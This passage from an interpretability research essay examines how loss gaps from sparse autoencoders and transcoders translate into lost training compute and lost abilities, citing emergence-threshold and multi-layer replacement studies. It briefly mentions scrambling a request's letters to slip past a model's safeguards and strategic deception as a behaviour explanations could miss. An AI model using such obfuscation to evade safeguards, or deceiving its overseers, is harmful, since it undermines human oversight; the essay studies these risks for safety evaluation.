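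Researchers are also finding ways to fit curves with less compute. The usual method is to train a model at every combination of size, data and training settings, although the fit uses only the best run at each level of compute. Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, used a search algorithm that picks the most informative runs and estimates the rest. It closely matched the full grid with 10 to 100 times less compute, but they have tested it only in simulations on existing collections of runs.

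Whether the savings are usable here depends on the precision required. With 1 per cent of the grid's compute, the predicted loss at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs differed from the full-grid prediction by 1.09 per cent on average. For a loss of about 2 nats, this is 0.022 nats, as large as the whole gap allowed by a test that requires keeping half the compute. With 10 per cent of the grid's compute, the difference was 0.04 per cent, or 0.0008 nats, which would be precise enough even for a test that requires keeping 90 per cent. However, Jha and colleagues measured agreement with the full grid, which can itself give a bad fit, as happened with the original Chinchilla constants.

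Unlike developers, outside researchers often have only one size of a model, or several sizes that differ in their training data, so they have to use a borrowed curve. In that case they should report the loss gap alongside a range of fractions, so that readers can redo the conversion when someone publishes a better curve.

### Where the SAE is inserted

Compute-equivalent fractions from different places in a model are not comparable as measures of explanation. If Gemma-7B had Chinchilla's curve, zeroing the MLP output at layer 13, which adds 0.045 nats of loss, would keep 34 per cent of the compute while explaining nothing about that output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' SAE at that site, with a gap of 0.022 nats, would keep 57 per cent. Both figures are well above GPT-4's 10 per cent, but they mostly reflect the parts of the model that were left untouched.

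The fraction therefore measures how much performance someone gives up by relying on the replacement. Because it doesn't measure how much of the component the explanation captured, the ablated loss at the same site is still useful. Methods can be compared by testing them at one site and reporting both the fraction and the ablated loss. The problem mostly disappears when vouching for a model, because the explanation then has to cover the whole model and the relevant gap is the one that remains when every part is replaced at once.

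We can infer little about that combined gap from high fractions at single sites. Suppose that replacing any one of ten sites adds a gap of 0.004 nats, so the model keeps 90 per cent of Chinchilla's compute. If the gaps add up to 0.040 nats when all ten are replaced, the model keeps only 37 per cent. The combined gap may be larger or smaller than this sum, since errors from one site can grow or partly cancel at the next.

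### Damaged large models and intact small ones

A replacement model with the same loss as a 22-billion-parameter model can have different abilities, because it keeps most of the original model's computation, with errors injected at one or more points. It might reproduce obscure facts that no small model could, but do badly on sentences that any small model would handle.

There is good evidence that some of the gap comes from how the later layers react to these errors. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Google's Gemma models around an unchanged SAE, using a method that adds a small number of trainable weights, reduced the loss gap by 30 to 55 per cent. Since the SAE still passed on the same kind of description, the later layers must have adapted to make better use of it.

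On the Chinchilla curve, a reduction of that size would raise a fraction of 10 per cent to between 18 and 32 per cent. The original figure therefore seems to have exaggerated how much information the SAE had lost. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the better score belongs to a different model and doesn't show that the SAE explains the original one any better. A developer could instead deploy the fine-tuned model with the SAE permanently installed and vouch for that, but would have to accept the remaining loss in performance.

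Because damaged models differ from small ones, the fraction of training compute lost is a limited guide to a model's abilities, but it is still a valid unit. A loss gap in nats is hard to judge because the value of a nat changes from model to model. Converting the gap into training compute puts it in terms developers already understand, since they know what they spent on the last tenfold increase in compute and roughly how much it improved their models.

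### Whether the explanation has to work on all text

Some interpretability researchers accept the conversion but doubt that it matters. They think comparing a replacement with a smaller model makes sense only if the replacement is meant to compete with the original on every kind of text. If the goal is to explain a narrow task, monitor a model or steer its behaviour, they think the better test is whether the SAE helps.

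A large loss gap also casts doubt on explanations of narrow tasks. A network has too few weights to store a separate algorithm for every small task, so it presumably reuses general ones. If researchers need different features to explain each task, and those features don't combine into a good account of the whole network, their explanations may fit the examples without identifying the variables the network uses. Such explanations could fail on new inputs. The risk is greatest for behaviour such as strategic deception, which might depend on the same general mechanisms that make the model capable across many domains.

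This argument depends on how neural networks are organised, which is an open question. A large model might get its abilities from an enormous number of crude, specialised rules, in which case someone could explain one task well without understanding most others. That would help only people who want to explain particular tasks. A developer who wants to vouch for the whole model would have even more to check.

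## How small differences in loss translate into abilities

A developer can use lost training compute to estimate how much weaker a replacement model is, but not which abilities it has lost. The lost abilities matter more for a safety claim. If the original model can write working malware and the replacement can't, the explanation must have left out something the original needs to write it. Nearly all the evidence on how loss relates to abilities comes from ordinary trained models, so applying it to replacement models requires assuming that the same relationship holds for them.

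### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on 12 tasks, and plotted the scores against the training loss. All three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly when their losses were equal. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against training compute instead, the models followed different curves on most tasks.

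They repeated the test with 28 smaller training runs, each on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and got the same result. Published figures for Meta's first Llama models also fitted the pattern, except for an early stretch of the largest model's training.

On eight of the tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. Each MMLU question has four options, so chance is 25 per cent. None of the 28 smaller runs scored clearly above chance on any of these four tasks.

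Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If the score is rescaled so that chance is zero, then

score(*L*) = *f*(*L*) if *L* < *η*, and 0 otherwise,

where *f* increases as the loss *L* falls and *η* is the emergence threshold. Earlier definitions used model size instead of loss. With a fixed amount of data, larger models reach a lower loss, so a threshold in loss implies one in size. The loss version also covers a small model that gets past the threshold by training for longer.

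Like the floor in a scaling law, the threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer.

### Hinges and exponentials

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave the definition a specific shape:

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

*B* is the chance score, *E* is the emergence threshold and *A* is the rate at which the score rises as loss falls below *E*. The graph is flat above *E* and slopes below it. Snell and colleagues fitted this function to partly and fully trained versions of OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The fitted threshold was 1.984 nats for GSM8K and 1.814 for MMLU, a difference of 0.17, whereas Du and colleagues found about the same threshold for both. Even the order in which abilities appear may therefore differ between model families.

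Other researchers use an exponential. Snell and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues in which performance closely followed an exponential function of the loss, which can be written as

score = *B* + *a*e<sup>−*cL*</sup>.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this curve, which has no threshold, to an average over many tasks. That average could be smooth even if every task had its own threshold. Snell and colleagues chose the hinge because it marks a definite starting point, and they were not trying to predict scores far beyond it.

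On the exponential, a replacement model's loss gap multiplies the above-chance part of the original model's score by e<sup>−*c*·gap</sup>, whatever the original's loss was. On the hinge, the gap removes a fraction gap/(*E* − *L*) of that part, so the same gap removes a larger fraction when the original's loss *L* is closer to the threshold *E*. Once the gap reaches *E* − *L*, the replacement scores at chance.

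### How large a gap each ability tolerates

Suppose for now that a replacement model has the same abilities as a trained model with the same loss. The largest gap that an ability can survive is then

tolerance = emergence threshold − loss of the original model.

If a model from the OpenLLaMA family has a loss of 1.75 nats and an explanation leaves a gap of 0.1, the replacement has a loss of 1.85. The result below uses the thresholds that Snell and colleagues measured. CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

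| Task | Emergence threshold (nats) | Tolerance (nats) | Above-chance score left after a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 0.234 | 57% |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 0.083 | none |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 0.077 | none |
| MMLU | 1.814 | 0.064 | none |

With this gap, the model can no longer answer MMLU questions but can still solve maths problems, although its maths score also falls. An ability is badly damaged well before the gap reaches its tolerance. Keeping 90 per cent of the above-chance score on MMLU would require a gap below 0.0064 nats.

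If the developer trains the original model further, to a loss of 1.65 nats, the tolerance for MMLU rises to 0.164 and the ability survives the same gap of 0.1. Older abilities therefore become more robust as a model improves, but an ability it has only just gained has a tolerance close to zero. If new abilities keep appearing as the loss falls, some ability's threshold will always be just above the model's current loss, so no gap is small enough to be safe for all of them. Du and colleagues caution, however, that new thresholds may not appear at larger scales.

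The same rule applies in units of compute. If an ability first appeared in a model family at half of the original model's training compute, a replacement must have a compute-equivalent fraction of at least 50 per cent to have that ability. A replacement at 10 per cent, like the one for GPT-4, would lack every emergent ability that the family gained during its last tenfold increase in compute. This makes it harder to vouch for a model, because the abilities that most worry safety researchers are ones that models have gained recently or may gain soon. Snell and colleagues' examples include deception, help with biological weapons and malicious software agents.

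Snell and colleagues also tried to predict a loss threshold that no model in the family had reached. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, had a loss of about 1.5 nats. By fine-tuning the models on varying amounts of APPS data and extrapolating, they put the threshold at 1.36 nats, which a model with roughly 325 billion parameters would reach. If Meta had trained such a model to 1.34 nats, a gap of more than about 0.02 nats would have put its loss back above the threshold for solving these problems.

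But the 90 per cent interval for that threshold runs from 1.32 to 1.39 nats, about three times as wide as the tolerance. For the four tasks in the table, Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, and the actual errors were between 0.003 and 0.064 nats. Predictions with errors of this size are useful for forecasting, but too imprecise for deciding in advance how small a loss gap has to be. A developer would have to wait for the finished model and find out at what loss its earlier checkpoints gained each ability.

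### Long answers

An MMLU answer is a single letter, while a program or a mathematical proof may take hundreds of tokens. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its loss is the sum of their losses. If the replacement model's loss is 0.01 nats higher than the original's on every token of a 500-token answer, its total loss is 5 nats higher, and its chance of producing exactly that answer is e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent, of the original's. If the original model gave the answer nine times out of ten, the replacement would give it about six times in a thousand.

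The gap per token would have to stay below 0.0014 nats to keep half of the original chance. That is stricter than keeping 90 per cent of Chinchilla's compute, which allows a gap of 0.003 or 0.004 nats.

The calculation is exact when only one answer is correct, as when a model must reproduce a long key or a passage from memory. But most tasks have many correct answers. A program works just as well with different variable names, and the steps of a proof can be worded differently. When the replacement makes one correct answer less likely, it may make another more likely, so the success rate can stay about the same.

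Suppose that only 50 of the 500 tokens decide whether the answer is right. If the loss on each of them rises by 0.01 nats, the success rate falls to about 61 per cent of its former value, rather than 0.7 per cent. But the same average gap could come from a rise of 0.1 nats on each of the 50 decisive tokens and none on the rest, which brings the figure back to 0.7 per cent. A model that writes out its reasoning may also correct its mistakes, so a wrong decisive token doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

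The per-token gap here is the one on the model's own answers, so the KL divergence on those answers is a better input than a loss gap on web pages.

### Abilities as separate units

How the damage is spread over tokens also matters for short answers. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known theory of how particular abilities contribute to the average loss. In this theory, a model's knowledge consists of separate units called quanta. A unit could be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Some units help with prediction more often than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first.

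Suppose that the *k*-th most useful unit helps on a fraction *p<sub>k</sub>* of tokens, and that these fractions follow a power law, with *p<sub>k</sub>* proportional to *k*<sup>−(*α*+1)</sup>. A token that needs a certain unit costs *b* nats before the model has learned the unit and *a* nats afterwards. If each token needs only one unit, a model that has learned the first *n* has an average loss of

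*L<sub>n</sub>* = *a* + (*b* − *a*) Σ<sub>*k*>*n*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* ≈ *a* + constant · *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>.

The average loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each ability all at once. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law in it, as in the scaling laws.

Michaud and colleagues first checked that this can happen by training a network on 500 small puzzles, some of which came up far more often than others. In each puzzle, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The total loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for the more frequent puzzles.

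Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The most common loss was close to zero, but these easy tokens contributed little to the average. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses between about 3.5 and 7 nats. The loss dropped suddenly at one model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. They attribute the improvement at several sizes to several units contributing to the same prediction.

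In this theory, losing unit *k* raises a replacement model's average loss by (*b* − *a*)*p<sub>k</sub>*. If an ability matters on one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss by 5 nats there, losing it entirely adds 0.0005 nats to the loss gap. A gap of 0.1 nats could therefore result from losing 200 such abilities. Even a gap of 0.004 nats, which corresponds to keeping 90 per cent of Chinchilla's compute on the original constants, could result from losing eight.

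The theory can also be used to estimate how many units separate two trained models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the six smaller Pythia models, using a fit with no floor. On that fit, a model with a 5 per cent higher loss than another has learned only about 56 per cent as many units. The missing units are the rarest, so they have little effect on the average loss.

The evidence that real language models learn this way is thin. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights the model would have to change to predict them better, and treated each group as a unit. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of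 the sudden drops could be noise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

The argument about hidden losses holds without the full theory as long as some abilities matter on only a few tokens, and there is direct evidence that some do. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on number sequences that had been cut into pieces and interleaved. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, and a label showed which sequence was about to resume. The model had to use the label to predict the first value after it, but could also use that first value to predict the second. The models learned to continue a sequence much earlier in training than they learned to restart one. Daniels and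 colleagues then removed connections within the models and found that separate circuits did the two tasks.

Researchers saw a similar delay in OLMo, a language model with public checkpoints. During training, it learned to continue a translation before it could reliably start one. A replacement model might therefore preserve the circuit for continuing and lose the one for starting. If the replacement's loss were 2 nats higher on the first token of a 50-token translation and unchanged on the rest, the average gap would be only 0.04 nats. But its probability of starting correctly would be 14 per cent of the original model's, and the translation would usually fail.

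### Whether the jumps come from the scoring rule

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergence is mostly an effect of how researchers score the answers. The usual scoring is all-or-nothing, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a task needs ten tokens and gives credit only if all of them are right. As a model's accuracy on each token rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its score rises from 11 to 60 per cent. In Snell and colleagues' summary of the argument, a continuous measure such as the probability of the correct answer would show steady progress instead.

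Du and colleagues tested this by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability of the correct option, still stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but they argue that this means little. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. In their tests the Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had crossed the threshold.

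Snell and colleagues also found thresholds on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used a continuous measure, which is good evidence that the scoring rule doesn't explain the thresholds on multiple-choice tasks. The threshold on GSM8K could still come partly from the scoring rule, because the model has to write out a solution and gets credit only if the final answer is correct.

A model's internal computation may also change more gradually than any score. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly build up internal features before they suddenly master a task. A model whose loss is still just above the threshold for an ability may therefore already contain most of the features that ability needs. Likewise, a replacement model that scores at chance could be missing only one feature, with the rest of the explanation correct.

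For someone who wants to rely on a replacement model, this dispute matters less than it seems. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, no ability vanishes at a particular gap, and the tolerances in the table above are too precise. But long answers still get worse, because the per-token losses add up whether or not the ability declines gradually. A user who needs a working program also cares about the all-or-nothing result.

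### Tasks that loss predicts badly

The tolerance formula requires the score to depend on the loss in a regular way, and on many tasks it doesn't seem to. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, the scores got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend. Where a score gets worse as the loss falls, a loss gap might improve it.

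The pattern also varied with the details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another, where the researchers had used a different number of answer choices. When Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web pages, the collection that looked better for conversational question answering depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code. So a small loss gap on web pages is weak evidence that an explanation preserves programming ability.

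The 39 per cent figure exaggerates the problem for loss gaps. It counts sudden jumps as irregular, though a jump at a known loss is what the tolerance formula needs. It also concerns forecasting a large model's score from the scores of small ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes doing this reliably as an unsolved problem. As with the conversion to compute, a developer testing a replacement can avoid forecasting by looking up how an earlier checkpoint or smaller sibling with the same loss scored. This works even if scores change irregularly with loss.

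That requires only that models with equal loss have equal abilities, and this claim has held up better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on it throughout *Small-Scale Experiments*, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that it holds across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stay the same.

The condition on the data matters because thresholds from one model family can't set a limit on the loss gap of another. Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA series that differed mainly in their training text, and measured the loss of both on the same web pages. The first series got above chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.23 nats and the second at 2.32. This difference of 0.09 nats isn't entirely due to the data, since the two series use different tokenizers, which also affects the loss per token. But it is larger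 than the tolerance for MMLU in the table.

### Abilities added by reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming exercises, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This process doesn't reward predicting web pages, so the loss on web text could stay the same or get worse while the model becomes much better at maths.

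The closest evidence comes from Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which trained models on example solutions instead of rewarding successful attempts. Fine-tuning moved the emergence threshold towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. At the same pretraining loss, a fine-tuned model could do well on GSM8K while a model given only a few examples in its prompt was still near chance. On MMLU, restricting the update of each weight matrix to rank one, the simplest kind of change, moved the threshold about as far as retraining all the weights. They don't know whether fine-tuning creates the ability or brings out one that the model already had.

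If reinforcement learning works in a similar way, two models with the same web-text loss can have very different abilities, and the difference can come from a simple change to the weights. An SAE trained on activations from web text could miss that change almost completely. The resulting replacement model would have a small loss gap on web text but might fail at tasks the original learned through reinforcement learning.

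The comparison with smaller siblings has a similar weakness. A sibling that has only been pretrained shows which abilities come with a given loss before reinforcement learning, so it is the wrong standard for a model that has had both kinds of training. The siblings would need the same reinforcement learning.

Part of the remedy is to measure the KL divergence between the original model and its replacement on different text. The developer can have the original attempt the relevant tasks, including any written reasoning, and compare the two models on those attempts. This covers the situations in which the original uses what it learned from reinforcement learning, but it misses abilities that none of the chosen tasks require.

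### Whether the curves apply to damaged models

The tolerance formula assumed that a replacement model has the same abilities as a trained model with the same loss. The evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities comes from models that reached their loss through training. Snell and colleagues consider it unclear whether this evidence applies even to distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model. A replacement model is a damaged version of a stronger model, so it differs even more from the models that were studied.

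The formula may be too pessimistic. Suppose a gap of 0.1 nats is spread evenly, so that every correct token loses about 10 per cent of its probability. On an MMLU question where the original model gave the right option a probability of 60 per cent and the next best 20 per cent, the replacement would give the right option 54 per cent and still choose it. Such damage would hardly change the MMLU score, although the table predicts a fall to chance.

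Assuming that a model run with an SAE has the same abilities as a trained model with the same loss may be too optimistic. Models tend to learn the most useful abilities first, so a trained model with a slightly higher loss mostly lacks rare ones. An SAE's errors need not follow that order, so they could break a basic ability and still leave a small average gap if that ability mattered on few tokens.

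SAEs may lose rare abilities as well, since most SAE designs found almost none of the rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' test with artificial activations. If the same is true in real models, a replacement would resemble a smaller trained model more than a randomly damaged model. But a feature that is rare in the training text can still be essential to a task the developer cares about.

A developer can test the assumption by choosing an earlier checkpoint or a smaller sibling with the same loss as the replacement and comparing their scores on the same tasks. If the scores are similar on every task, the emergence thresholds are a fair guide to what the replacement has lost. Otherwise, the developer has to measure the damage separately for each task by running the replacement on it.

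## How large the gap is in today's replacement models

Replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction adds roughly 0.1 to 0.2 nats of loss in several recent measurements on open models. Replacing several layers at once can add ten times as much, because each SAE after the first receives activations that earlier SAEs have altered. Many published figures come from the easier test, in which every SAE gets its input from the intact model.

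### One layer at a time

The broadest recent set of SAEs and transcoders covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) called this coverage essential for studying behaviours that appear only in larger models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) measured loss gaps on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, from the same kind of text that Google used to train Gemma 3. They plot the gaps without listing the values, but report that more active features and larger dictionaries both reduced the gap without much effect on how interpretable the features were.

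In Gemma 3, SAEs on the residual stream consistently had larger loss gaps than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although all three left a similar share of the variance unexplained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found the same difference between residual-stream and MLP SAEs in Gemma-7B.

In Qwen3, by contrast, SAEs on attention outputs did worst. He and colleagues suggest that attention outputs depend more on interactions between words, so errors in them do more harm later in the model, but the same should then be true of Gemma. McDougall and colleagues trained their attention SAEs on activations from before attention's final linear step, while He and colleagues used activations from after it. The models and test texts also differed, so it is unclear which difference matters.

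The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of site. He et al. tested SAEs at all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. On the residual stream and MLP outputs, the SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next three, and then gradually improved. Testing only the first layer or a late one would therefore give an overly optimistic result. Raising the number of active features from 80 to 160 generally improved the loss but hardly changed the share of variance explained.

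Inserting an SAE can even lower the loss in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next token. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports negative loss gaps in the early layers of two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, when few SAE features were active. The effect was absent or much weaker in the ordinary language models used for comparison.

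These gaps can't be compared in size with the others, because the loss covers only the hidden tokens and weights them according to how much of the passage is hidden.

### Clean and altered inputs

When researchers replace several layers, they can choose the input to each SAE in two ways. In the clean test, also called teacher-forced replacement, each SAE reconstructs an activation recorded from the intact model. In the sequential test, each SAE reconstructs the activation that results from the earlier replacements.

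Only the sequential test shows how the replacement model performs on its own, because in the clean test the original model supplies the right activation at every replaced layer.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on the residual streams of two open models. They replaced four of the 24 layers in Pythia-1.4B and four to seven of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE had 65,536 features and was trained on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

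They compared ordinary SAEs with a new design, the residualized sparse autoencoder (ReSAE), which uses the fact that much of the residual stream passes from layer to layer with little change. An ordinary SAE at layer 12 has to describe all of it again, including everything that the SAE at layer 6 has already described. A ReSAE describes only what is new. The researchers first fit a linear map with a constant term, which predicts the activation at layer 12 from the one at layer 6:

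predicted *h*<sub>12</sub> = *A h*<sub>6</sub> + *c*.

They then train the SAE on the difference between the actual activation and this prediction. To rebuild the full activation at layer 12, they apply the same linear map to the layer 6 reconstruction and add the SAE's output. In the sequential test, the prediction also starts from the previous reconstruction, so the subtraction removes any earlier error that the map carries forward. This makes the SAE's input more like its training inputs.

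With 320 active features per SAE, replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398 nats in the clean test, a gap of 0.138. Results were worse in the sequential test, where ordinary SAEs did better than ReSAEs with 40 or 80 active features but worse with 160 or 320. Poduval and colleagues suggest that a ReSAE with too few features leaves out information that the linear map can't recover.

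On Gemma-2-9B, the results differed much more between tests than between designs. The table gives these results alongside the single-layer gaps that Delisle and Tan measured. The last column gives e<sup>−gap</sup>, the fraction of the right token's original probability that typically remains.

| Model and type of SAE | Study | Layers replaced | Active features per SAE | Input to each SAE | Gap (nats) | Probability kept |
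|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Delisle and Tan | 1 | 64 | clean | 0.089 | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary | Delisle and Tan | 1 | 64 | clean | 0.115 | 89% |
| Pythia-6.9B, ordinary | Delisle and Tan | 1 | 64 | clean | 0.238 | 79% |
| Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE | Poduval and colleagues | 4 | 320 | clean | 0.138 | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ReSAE | Poduval and colleagues | 4 to 7 | 160 | clean | 0.026 to 0.058 | 94 to 97% |
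| Gemma-2-9B, ReSAE | Poduval and colleagues | 4 to 7 | 160 | altered | 0.743 to 1.093 | 34 to 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | Poduval and colleagues | 4 to 7 | 160 | altered | 1.591 to 2.371 | 9 to 20% |

The three Gemma rows are directly comparable because they use the same model, layers and number of active features per SAE. The ReSAE gap was at least 12 times as large in the sequential test as in the clean one. On the published Chinchilla curve, a model with a gap of 0.026 to 0.058 nats would match the loss of one trained with between a quarter and a half of the compute, while a gap of 0.743 nats would correspond to about 0.01% of the compute. Gemma doesn't follow that curve, so these figures only indicate the scale of the difference.

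The other rows are harder to compare because the tokenizers, numbers of features and test text differ. The intact Pythia-1.4B had a loss of 3.190 nats in Delisle and Tan's study, but Poduval and colleagues measured 2.260 for a version trained on deduplicated text. That difference is several times larger than the gap of 0.138, and most of it probably comes from the test text.

### Why the clean test is so lenient

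The clean test on several layers is easier than it sounds when the SAEs replace the whole residual stream. Suppose a researcher replaces layers 2, 10, 18 and 26 of Gemma with ordinary SAEs. The SAE at layer 26 receives the intact model's activation and overwrites everything in the residual stream at that point, which erases the effects of the SAEs at layers 2, 10 and 18. The result is identical to replacing layer 26 alone.

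ReSAEs differ somewhat, because each reconstruction builds on the previous one. An error at layer 2 can reach layer 26 through the linear maps, but it never passes through the model's own attention and MLP layers, which can turn a small error into a large one. The gap of 0.026 to 0.058 nats is therefore closer to a single-layer result than to a test of four to seven layers.

Transcoders don't have this problem because each one replaces only what one MLP adds to the residual stream. The errors from all the layers therefore stay in the stream and add up, even if every transcoder receives a clean input.

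Some of the ReSAEs' advantage over ordinary SAEs may also come from using more features. An ordinary SAE at layer 26 has to reconstruct the entire activation from about 160 features. A ReSAE at the same layer adds 160 features to a prediction based on the earlier reconstructions, so with seven replaced layers, up to 1,120 features can contribute to its reconstruction. Anyone interpreting the layer 26 activation would have to consider all of them. A fairer comparison would give ordinary SAEs the same total number of features.

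Even so, the ReSAE results show again that reconstructing more of an activation doesn't necessarily preserve more of what the model uses. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90 per cent of the variance, depending on the number of active features. ReSAEs explained only 78 to 86 per cent, but had the lower loss at every sparsity level in the clean test.

### Whether single-layer gaps add up

It would save work if a developer could measure the gap at each layer separately and add them up. Poduval and colleagues tested this by subtracting the sum of the single-layer gaps from the gap in the sequential test:

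overinteraction = joint gap − sum of single-layer gaps.

A positive value would mean that the errors make each other worse. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs gave large negative values, especially with few active features, which means the joint gap was much smaller than the sum of the separate gaps.

One plausible explanation is that the SAEs at different layers lose much of the same information. If the SAE at layer 6 has already dropped a detail, dropping it again at layer 12 adds little to the loss gap, but summing the single-layer gaps counts the loss of that detail twice.

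With 80 or more active features, ReSAEs gave values much closer to zero, so their single-layer gaps predicted the joint gap better. But a value near zero doesn't mean the joint gap is small. On Pythia with 80 active features, the ordinary SAE had a strongly negative value and still had the smaller joint gap.

The sum could serve as a cautious upper estimate if the joint gap were always smaller than the sum, but the evidence for that comes from four layers of one small model. A developer who wants to know the joint gap has to run the sequential test.

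### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen and colleagues ran a sequential test of this kind on their 18-layer model, and a replacement with ten million features agreed with the original 50 per cent of the time. Smaller replacements agreed less often, as did those built from transcoders that each handle a single layer.

The 50 per cent figure doesn't mean that the replacement model had lost half of the original's ability. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly, and even an equally good model would miss some of these, because its mistakes would fall on different tokens. A fairer measure would also include tokens that the original got wrong, where the replacement could do better.

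But 50 per cent is a low level of faithfulness. If a passage contained ten such tokens and the chance of agreement on each were independent, the two models would agree on all ten only about one time in a thousand. The replacement model also still used the original's attention layers, so the test covered only part of the network.

The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs fairly well on average. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 per cent. The error was therefore nearly twice as high for the larger model, even though its transcoder had more features in total and more active per token.

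### What the error terms do

The replacement model often disagreed with the original, so Ameisen and colleagues used a corrected version to explain particular answers. This version adds the transcoders' errors back in at every layer and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors fixed at their values from the original run.

These added errors, called error terms, appear in the researchers' diagrams as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs. Each is a vector of numbers that the explanation needs but can't account for.

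Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much of the output depends on these unexplained numbers, called error terms. Their replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the words of the prompt. In one example, the score was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for single-layer ones, with the other 39 and 63 per cent of the influence coming from error terms.

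The completeness score is less strict and gives partial credit when most of the inputs to the important nodes come from features or words. The two kinds of transcoder scored almost the same on it, 0.80 and 0.78. The two measures differ because of long chains. When a little of each step's input comes from an error term, the explained share shrinks with every step back towards the prompt, and single-layer transcoders tend to produce longer chains.

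Some open transcoders do no better on the replacement score than the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested both on 30 prompts, keeping only the most active neurons so that both had the same number of active units. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but transcoders trained with a fixed number of active features did not.

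When a researcher changes a feature, the error terms stay fixed, even though the values needed to match the original model might change. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much this matters by making the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects.

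Where the error terms are concentrated matters for safety work. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program that would search a computer for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled to hide its meaning. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace how it had recognised the request as harmful, because almost all of the diagram's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. They think this happened because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, and an average over ordinary text would be a poor guide to failures like this.

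### Benchmark scores after substitution

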